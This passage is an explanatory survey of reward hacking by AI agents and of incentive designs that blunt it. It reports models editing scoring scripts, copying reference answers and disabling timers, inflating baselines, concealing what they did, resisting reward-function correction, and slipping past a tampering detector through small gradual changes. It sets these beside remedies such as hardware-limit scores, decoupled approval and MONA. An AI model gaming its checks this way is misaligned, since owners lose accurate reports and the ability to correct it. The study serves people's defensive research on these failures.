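An agent that can edit the scoring program can inflate its result without hiding any work. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked small open models to improve a machine-learning system and let them change any file, including the scoring program. The models changed how the score was calculated or reported in half of the episodes, though nobody had told them to. Recalculating the score with an untouched copy of the program made these edits useless.

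That rate is a weak guide to other agents. The experiment used two versions of the agent equally often, so one version that always edited the file and another that never did would also give 50%. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. But when the agent could edit the script, reported scores were often well above the true ones, so at least some edits inflated the scores.

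Measured running times can be misleading even when nobody tampers with the clock. Budanaz and colleagues cite a study that retimed programs from four benchmarks, running each 30 times. Only 6.11% of the programs that the benchmarks had labelled fast were significantly faster than the originals. If running times vary by a few per cent and an agent reports the best of many attempts, it can show a small gain without having made one. This is the same selection effect as choosing the worst of twelve months as a baseline, except that the agent selects the outcome.

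### METR's tests of o3 in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a leading model, tampered with the scoring of one task, which was to write a fast kernel. The model found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the real running time.

How often this happened depended heavily on the tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

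The forum post *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the task most prone to hacking, in which a model must speed up a program that trains a neural network while keeping the resulting network nearly the same. The scoring program compares the result with a reference network, so a model can copy the reference and skip the training. METR points out that models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given them the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

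METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the fast kernel followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR added one of four instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs.

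People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

### Rates in 2026

Models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as copying stored answers. The share of tasks in which they took a shortcut ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among OpenAI's models it ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, so knowing who developed a model does little to help predict how it will behave.

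AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested newer models on finding hidden codes in computer systems within set limits. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates in 475 runs per model were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The rate did not fall steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. AISI and Thaman used different tasks, so GPT-5.4's higher rate than o3's does not by itself show that OpenAI's models have become more likely to cheat.

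Both sets of rates are for cheating in general, but Thaman also reports separate figures for tasks that involved improving a program's performance. These tasks had the highest overall rate of cheating among the four kinds of work. o3 exploited the evaluation in 14.5% of them, compared with 7.5% of tasks that involved preparing data and training a simple model on it.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated, and this choice can change their results more than any real difference between models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of the length of tasks this model can complete ranged from 11.3 hours of human work to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable. Anyone comparing this model with its predecessor could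 report small or very large progress from the same runs.

### Did any agent slow the baseline?

An agent could also meet a speedup target by slowing the old program instead of improving the new one. The closest thing to a documented case is an example in Thaman's paper, in which an agent has to make a program for multiplying tables of numbers four times as fast. The agent edits the benchmark to add 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time and run fewer timed repetitions. It then reports a speedup of 5.1 times, most of which comes from these edits.

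Thaman describes the example as a synthetic reconstruction of patterns that recurred in the tests, not a recorded run, and does not report how often an agent changed a baseline. In the example, the agent changes the baseline's recorded time but not the old program's actual speed. A fixed addition like this distorts the result most when programs run quickly. Adding 50 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond baseline makes an unchanged program look six times as fast, while adding it to a one-second baseline makes the program look only 5% faster.

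The other exploits described here made the agent's own program look faster or its result look correct, partly because evaluators often prevent agents from changing the baseline. Lin and colleagues prepared the reference timings separately from the process that ran the agent's code. Luo and colleagues let their agents edit only the kernel and kept the reference program and the benchmark fixed. An agent in either system would have to bypass an additional safeguard before it could slow the baseline.

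It is also easier for an agent to manipulate the measured time of its own program than that of the baseline. Once the new program is faster than the old one, taking a second off its measured time raises the speedup more than adding a second to the baseline's. Evaluators usually know how long the baseline takes, so a sudden slowdown would stand out, but nobody knows in advance how fast the new program should be.

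But researchers have hardly looked for slowed baselines. Lin and colleagues' categories all describe tricks in the submitted program, and checking that program's code and output could miss that the reference had become slower. Thaman's tampering category covers any edit to the scoring program, so it would not distinguish an inflated baseline from an altered timer.

*CUDA-L1* offers slightly better evidence that the behaviour is rare. In every round, Li and colleagues ran the reference and the new program in random order and timed both afresh. This gave the model at least some chance to interfere with the reference, but none of the exploits they list did so. However, they do not report searching for this behaviour specifically, and the model could already get large rewards by hiding work from the timer.

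The lack of cases therefore reflects how researchers build these tests more than what agents would do if they had access to the baseline. Language models do worsen a baseline when training rewards it. Cho and colleagues found that their models made their own first answers worse. Those answers were the baseline, so the models could change it without access to a scoring system. A coding agent asked every week to improve on its own last version would be in the same position.

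### Misaligned goals or unclear tasks?

METR concluded that o3 knew what users wanted and seemed to have goals that conflicted with theirs. METR's main evidence is that o3 disavowed its plan when asked and continued to hack after clear instructions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to hide what it had done. A misunderstanding would not easily explain this, because an agent that believed its shortcut was allowed would have no reason to hide it.

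Other evidence suggests that unclear tasks contribute to cheating. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models called it wrong less than half of the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. o3's answers were also mixed, and on some tasks it consistently judged that its actions matched the user's intentions. METR suggests that a model might also treat a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

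People also find some shortcuts hard to classify. Lower precision accounts for 44% of the submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected, although they allow it under other conditions. In one task set by Budanaz and colleagues, agents could read the program that generated practice inputs and see that it always placed the item they had to find in the same region. Twelve final answers searched that region first and failed on hidden inputs that also had a match elsewhere. An engineer who knew that all future data would look like the practice data might have written the same search. The agents had no such assurance, but they may have made a bad assumption rather than tried to cheat.

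A model's written reasoning can't establish whether it thought an exploit was legitimate. Thaman found that, in models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit reason, which often described the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. The models may have thought it was legitimate. But a person who knowingly cuts corners can also call it efficient, and the written reasoning may not match what led to the action.

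Experiments that change one thing at a time give stronger evidence, and they suggest that unclear instructions explain only part of the gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models explicitly not to exploit particular features of a task, and in other tests let them give up if they could not complete the task. Both measures substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. METR's more general warnings had almost no effect on o3, so naming the forbidden shortcut may work better than a general request not to cheat.

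Thaman also made the honest solution harder while leaving the available shortcuts the same. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3 and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest increases could be chance, but chance is unlikely to raise the rate in every model. The added difficulty made the shortcuts more attractive but no more permissible, so misunderstanding alone cannot explain the increase.

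Models can do this without a lasting desire to deceive. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so they have probably carried over habits that earned reward in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 301% in coding tasks but only 43% in other tasks, as one would expect if the models had learned the habit largely from coding exercises. Thaman found a similar gap between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained mainly on examples exploited 0.6% of tasks, and the one trained by reinforcement learning exploited 13.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. AISI likewise attributes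 cheating to training techniques and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Such a habit could make an agent cheat even when it understands the instructions and has no wider plan. For an owner deciding whether to trust the agent, this is still a form of misalignment, because the agent does something it could recognize as unwanted. It is less alarming than a stable hidden goal, because different training might remove it. But METR warns that punishing every detected hack could teach a model to hack in ways that are harder to detect.

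Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents large programs to build and tests of each separate feature, then runs hidden tests that combine the features. It counts any drop in the pass rate as reward hacking. By this measure, weaker models hack more. One blatant exploit was a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that had memorized the test inputs. But the measure also counts an agent as hacking if it honestly tries to build a database and fails to make the parts work together. Thaman, who looks for specific actions such as reading hidden answers or editing the scoring program, found the lowest rates in two of the most capable models and much higher rates in others that completed about as many tasks.

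## Rules that weaken the incentive, and what they cost

An owner who cannot catch every manipulation can still change the rules so that the agent gains less from manipulation. Some rules prevent the agent from influencing the baseline or reduce the baseline's effect on the score. For AI agents, the designer can also change how training assigns credit.

### A limit set by the hardware

Speedup has no ceiling, so a slow enough baseline can make any program look good. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore added a second fixed point to their scale, the shortest time in which the processor could possibly do the work. A program has to carry out a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes. Dividing each by the processor's top rate gives two times, and the limit L is the longer of them. If the baseline takes T_b and the new program takes T_k, the "speed-of-light"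 or SOL score is

S = (T_b − L) / [(T_b − L) + (T_k − L)].

A program that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and the program takes 75:

| Baseline (ms) | Speedup | SOL score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 13.3 | 0.97 |

The limit bounds what an agent can gain from a slow baseline but does not remove it. Doubling the baseline from 100 to 200 raises the SOL score as much as cutting the program's own time from 75 to 58. For small changes, adding a millisecond to the baseline raises the score as much as taking (T_k − L)/(T_b − L) of a millisecond off the program. With a baseline of 100 and a program time of 75, that is half a millisecond, compared with three quarters under speedup. The fraction falls to almost nothing as the program's time nears the limit.

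Lin and colleagues found that a program's speedup over a plain version written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, barely correlated with its distance from the hardware's speed limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). If every PyTorch version were equally far from its limit, the correlation would be −1, because each gain in speed would bring the program closer to the limit. The speedups therefore depended heavily on how slow each PyTorch version was. Some programs ran ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

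Lin and colleagues also report that the SOL score correlates at 0.98 with h, the share of the gap between PyTorch and the limit that a program closes, while speedup correlates at 0.81. The 0.98 is weaker support for the score than it seems, because with PyTorch as the baseline the score equals 1/(2 − h), and that formula guarantees a high correlation.

The SOL score does little to prevent tampering with the measurement. A clock altered to show 60 milliseconds instead of 75 raises the score just as a real improvement would. A time below the limit can expose the tampering, and Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason for an audit. But the limit is estimated from the size of the data, not their values, so a program that exploits repeated values might legitimately run faster than the limit.

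An owner could drop the baseline and score only L/T_k, much as NVIDIA's kernel teams measure performance as a percentage of the limit. That leaves no baseline to manipulate, but even an excellent program will score poorly on a problem where the estimated limit is out of reach.

Lin and colleagues keep a baseline, and may replace it as faster programs appear so that the benchmark stays difficult. This can bring back the ratchet effect. If the 75-millisecond program becomes the new baseline, its score drops from 0.67 to 0.5, so an agent that expects to compete again has a reason to withhold its best program. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for Huawei's processors and plans to refresh the baselines when the hardware or its standard software improves. An agent's own results have less influence on these updates.

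### References that someone else wrote

Few tasks outside computing have a physical limit that can serve as an anchor. A good solution by somebody with no stake in the agent's score is more widely available. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents speed up 32 scientific programs they are given. On one task, solving a large system of equations, an agent's program was about 26 times as fast as the original. The researchers then wrote their own solver, which was 21 to 22 times as fast as the original. The agent's program was only 1.19 to 1.25 times as fast as that solver.

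Both comparisons are accurate, but the second better shows how far the agent went beyond what a knowledgeable person could write. The researchers knew the task and had seen earlier attempts, and they do not claim their solver is the best possible.

For all 32 tasks, they also tried a reference that takes less work to produce. Before any runs, they fixed a set of standard build and runtime settings that left the source code unchanged. Only one program, a molecular simulation, became more than 1.25 times as fast with these settings, reaching 2.23 times its original speed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 2.18 to 2.21 times the original speed on the same program in three runs, so it did no better than the standard settings. Across all tasks, the new reference lowered agents' scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 points out of 100, which suggests that poor settings explain little of the agents' success elsewhere.

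An independent reference rules out baseline manipulation if the agent cannot alter it, and baseline selection if the owner specifies it before seeing any results. The main drawback is the expert labour needed to build one. Liu and colleagues, for example, wrote a full solver for one of 32 tasks. Such a reference also becomes a weak baseline as methods improve.

### Targets based on comparable colleagues

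Where no expert reference exists, an owner can look at others who do the same job. In the ratchet model, the next target rises by a share λ of the agent's surplus over the current one. Suppose the owner now gives the surplus of comparable agents a weight of w and the agent's own surplus a weight of 1 − w. If the agent cannot affect its peers' results, the effective bonus becomes

b × ρ / (ρ + λ(1 − w)).

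With a discount rate ρ of 10% and λ = 0.5, an agent keeps 17% of the bonus if its target depends only on its own past, and 50% if 80% of the target's weight is on its peers.

Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila studied 376 branches of a travel company over five years. According to IESE Business School's *The Tao of target setting* (2015), they concluded that targets work better when they take account of comparable branches as well as each branch's own past. Comparing branches helps an owner distinguish lasting gains from temporary ones. An improvement across every branch may come from new technology that will still be there next year, while an improvement at only one may come from effort its staff cannot repeat. The study is better evidence about how to set targets than about how hard people work in response.

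Pablo Casas-Arce, Michal Matejka and their colleagues looked more directly at effort in 354 units of a European government agency that helped long-term unemployed people find jobs. The agency had sorted the units into 12 peer groups. *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that in well-matched groups, where results rose and fell together, the agency relied more on peers when it set new targets, and managers kept up their performance through the fourth quarter. In poorly matched groups, managers who met their targets early tended to slacken.

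The formula predicts this pattern, but the agency did not create well-matched and poorly matched groups at random, so the units may have differed in other ways. (Matejka also co-wrote the later study that rejected the ratchet effect among senior managers.) Peer results also did not help the agency foresee shocks. It set tougher targets for 2008 after a good 2007, and by 2009 the recession had pushed spending above them.

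Comparison with peers can also backfire. In 2005 the economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul reported on a British fruit farm where the pay per kilogram fell as the average productivity of the group rose. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilogram, productivity rose by at least 50%. Under the old scheme, workers had kept the peer baseline low by working slowly together. They held back more alongside friends, but only where they could see one another.

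Competing for a prize can lead people to harm their rivals. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm (2010) paid people to prepare letters and envelopes, and let them judge one another's work. When a prize depended on doing better than the others, participants were more likely to mark their rivals down. They also worked less, because they expected their rivals to mark them down too. The agency's units operated independently, which left them fewer opportunities for sabotage.

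Copies of one AI model would make very well-matched peers, but because they are so similar, they might all learn to ship less in March. The peer average would then fall along with each copy's own output, and no agent would stand out.

### Promises not to raise the target

An owner could also promise not to change the target. The agent would then keep its full bonus, but the owner would pay for the same improvement indefinitely. Such promises are hard to keep once the results show that the target was too easy.

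Suppose the owner compromises by fixing the target for five years and then resetting it to the latest output. At a discount rate of 10%, a lasting improvement made at the start of the five years is worth 38% of what it would earn the agent under a permanently fixed target, while one made in the fifth year is worth only 9%. An agent that discovers an improvement in the fifth year can get 34% by waiting until just after the reset to make it. The five-year promise therefore encourages improvement early on but gives the agent a reason to hide late discoveries. Macartney's results from North Carolina support the general idea, though the schools there had received no such promise.

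A promise also preserves any earlier manipulation, as Rumford's frozen baseline preserved its inflated readings. Freezing a baseline is safe only if the owner measures it before the agent knows it will count.

### Random control groups

In an electricity scheme, the utility can leave a random group of customers out of each event and use their average consumption as the baseline for the others. One customer in a large group can hardly change that average.

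The method measures savings much more accurately for groups than for individuals. Suppose customers' use varies with a standard deviation of 1 kWh. Comparing 100 participants with 100 controls gives the average saving with a standard error of about 0.14 kWh. For one participant, the standard error is about 1 kWh, which could easily hide a real saving of 0.5 kWh. If the utility based individual payments on this comparison, it would reward households that always use little electricity.

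If a tenth of the customers sit out each event as a control group, the grid gets roughly a tenth less relief than it could have had. The control group is also measured with the same meters and definitions as the participants, so a fault that affects one group more than the other still distorts the result.

### Self-reported baselines with penalties

Penalties can make honest reporting the best strategy for customers who report their own baselines, even though self-reporting seems to invite exaggeration. In the schemes that Ellman and Xiao summarize, the utility calls on only some customers in each event and penalizes the rest if their consumption differs from what they reported.

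*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) gives conditions under which this works. Let r be the reward per kWh, e the price of electricity and α the chance that the utility calls on a given customer. Overstating the baseline by 1 kWh earns the customer r if the utility calls. Otherwise, the customer has to pay the penalty or avoid it by using an extra kWh, which costs e. If the penalty is at least e, exaggeration costs at least e either way, so honesty is optimal when

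α × r ≤ (1 − α) × e, or equivalently α ≤ e/(r + e).

At Consolidated Edison's reward of $3 and an electricity price of 20 cents, α can be at most 1/16, so the utility would have to enrol 16,000 customers to call on 1,000. By the same reasoning, a battery that can move a kWh into the measured hours for 2 cents would lower the limit to 1/151. A harsher penalty would not help, because the customer can avoid it by using the electricity.

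Penalties also fall on honest customers, because they do not know exactly how much electricity they will use tomorrow. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) asks customers for a single figure, which is simple but does not let them express uncertainty. In *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (2022), customers instead report probabilities a day ahead, then their actual baselines and costs in real time.

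*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) explains that a designer cannot exactly refund an honest customer's average penalty, because calculating the refund requires the customer's true demand, which the designer does not know. If the refund is approximate, the proven upper limit on an honest customer's expected penalty rises in proportion to the strength of the penalty. The support for all these schemes is mathematical and assumes that customers work out their best response.

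### Judging plans by the current reward function

The designer of an AI agent can also choose how it evaluates its plans. Everitt and colleagues analyse a method called current-reward-function optimization, which is meant to remove the agent's reason to tamper with its reward function. At each step, the agent

1. takes the reward function in force at that moment
2. simulates the states that different plans would lead to
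3. scores all of these states with that one function
4. carries out the first action of the best plan.

Changing the function for tomorrow does not in itself improve any plan's score today.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method on their grid of rocks and diamonds. The initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, but a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that uses the current reward function leaves the reward-switching tiles alone, but it avoids the user if it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its goal will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

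The agent that foresees the change to its reward function protects that function from accidents, but also from the owner's corrections. The agent that doesn't foresee the change accepts corrections but cannot prepare for them, so it may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them.

The protection for a relative target depends on how the designer writes the formula. Suppose the warehouse shipped 1,000 orders a day in February, and the agent considers shipping 833 a day in March and 1,000 in April.

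- If the baseline is a setting within the reward function, the agent scores both months against its current value of 1,000. Holding back costs 16.7 percentage points in March and gains nothing in April.
- If the function compares each month with the month before, the agent expects −16.7% in March and +20% in April. Holding back now gains 3.3 points.

In the second case, the agent never changes the reward function, so using the current one gives no protection. The method also doesn't stop an agent from feeding false data to an unchanged function, as with the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function has no other effect on the world. An agent that could win other people's trust by changing its reward function might still have a reason to do so.

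### Ratings for actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent can corrupt any feedback it receives. A supervisor rates actions by how good they seem overall, including their later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training adjusts the policy using only the rated action.

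Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent carried out, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Suppose instead that the agent draws two actions independently, carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. The agent then tampers half the time regardless of which action is being rated. This adds 5 on average to both ratings, so working gets 6 and tampering gets 5. The extra points cancel for the same reason that subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged.

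The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world, which *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes in more detail. The agent's real task is to collect apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
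| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary learning with ratings it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval and training the agent to consider only the next rating. Drawing the actions separately reduced tampering further. The policy-gradient form of decoupled approval had the same 6% tampering rate as an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, which suggests that much of the remaining tampering was accidental. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

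These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. Uesato and colleagues generated the ratings with a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Their proofs also assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. An agent that persuades its supervisor to favour a particular action violates this assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do too.

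### Approval in advance instead of later rewards

Training that credits each step separately, as SCoRe does, cannot teach an agent to prepare for the future. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restores some foresight by crediting each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not draw on what actually happened.

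Suppose the warehouse agent wants to close a packing line for a week in March to install a faster one. The owner can approve the plan in March because it makes sense, and the agent gets credit for it then. If the agent ships less in March without such a plan, the owner has no reason to approve, and a better percentage in April brings no credit for what the agent did in March.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them, which resembles setting its own baseline. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were demanding. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and scored well on them but badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but it did better on the hidden tests. Both versions used the same feedback, so the difference came from how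 training assigned credit. The setting was artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from its summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA it did not, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality.

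The ban on using outcomes proved essential. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden hints returned. An owner who approves March's plan only after seeing April's figures would also restore the incentive to hold back.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so the programming model could still write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. An agent can also mislead the overseer about its plan. MONA gives up good strategies that nobody can recognize in advance, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In a small simulated world, the researchers recovered some performance by letting the agent look further ahead, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest trying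 better monitoring first.

### Which remedy closes which route

The table sets each remedy against the four routes to a relative target.

| Remedy | Baseline manipulation | Baseline selection | Change of frame | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit in the score | Pays less | Pays less | Open, except for impossible times | Rewarded, most strongly near the limit |
| Independent reference | Closed | Closed if named in advance | Open | Rewarded, but too easily once the reference is old |
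| Peer-based target | Own past matters less, but harming peers pays | Closed if the owner picks the peers | Open | Rewarded, but sharing it with peers is not |
| Target fixed for five years | Open only before a reset | Closed | Open | Rewarded early, delayed late |
| Random control group | Nearly closed for one customer | Closed | Open | Measured well only for groups |
| Self-report with penalties | Closed if the utility calls on few customers | Closed | Open | Rewarded, minus penalties for honest errors |
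| Current reward function | Closed if the baseline is a setting | Open if the function allows a choice | Closed for the formula, open for its data | Rewarded, but corrections may meet resistance |
| Decoupled approval | Closed if it shifts all ratings equally | Same condition | Same condition | Depends on the supervisor's foresight |
| MONA | Closed between steps | Open within a step | Open within a step | Lost if the overseer cannot foresee it |

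Most of the remedies don't prevent manipulation of definitions and instruments, so an owner still needs to check those separately. This is also true of log scores, although they make round trips unprofitable.

The more the owner protects the baseline from the agent's influence, the less the owner can update it with what the agent's performance reveals. Suppose the owner sets a target of 1,000 orders a day for a warehouse that turns out to be capable of 1,200, and the agent ships 1,200 throughout. Assume a 10% discount rate. If the target closes half the gap each year, it reaches 1,194 after five years, but the agent keeps only 17% of the incentive to improve. If it closes a tenth of the gap each year, the agent keeps 50%, but the target is still only 1,082 after five years. A target that never moves preserves the whole incentive, but the owner keeps paying for 200 orders a day that the warehouse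 could have shipped from the start.
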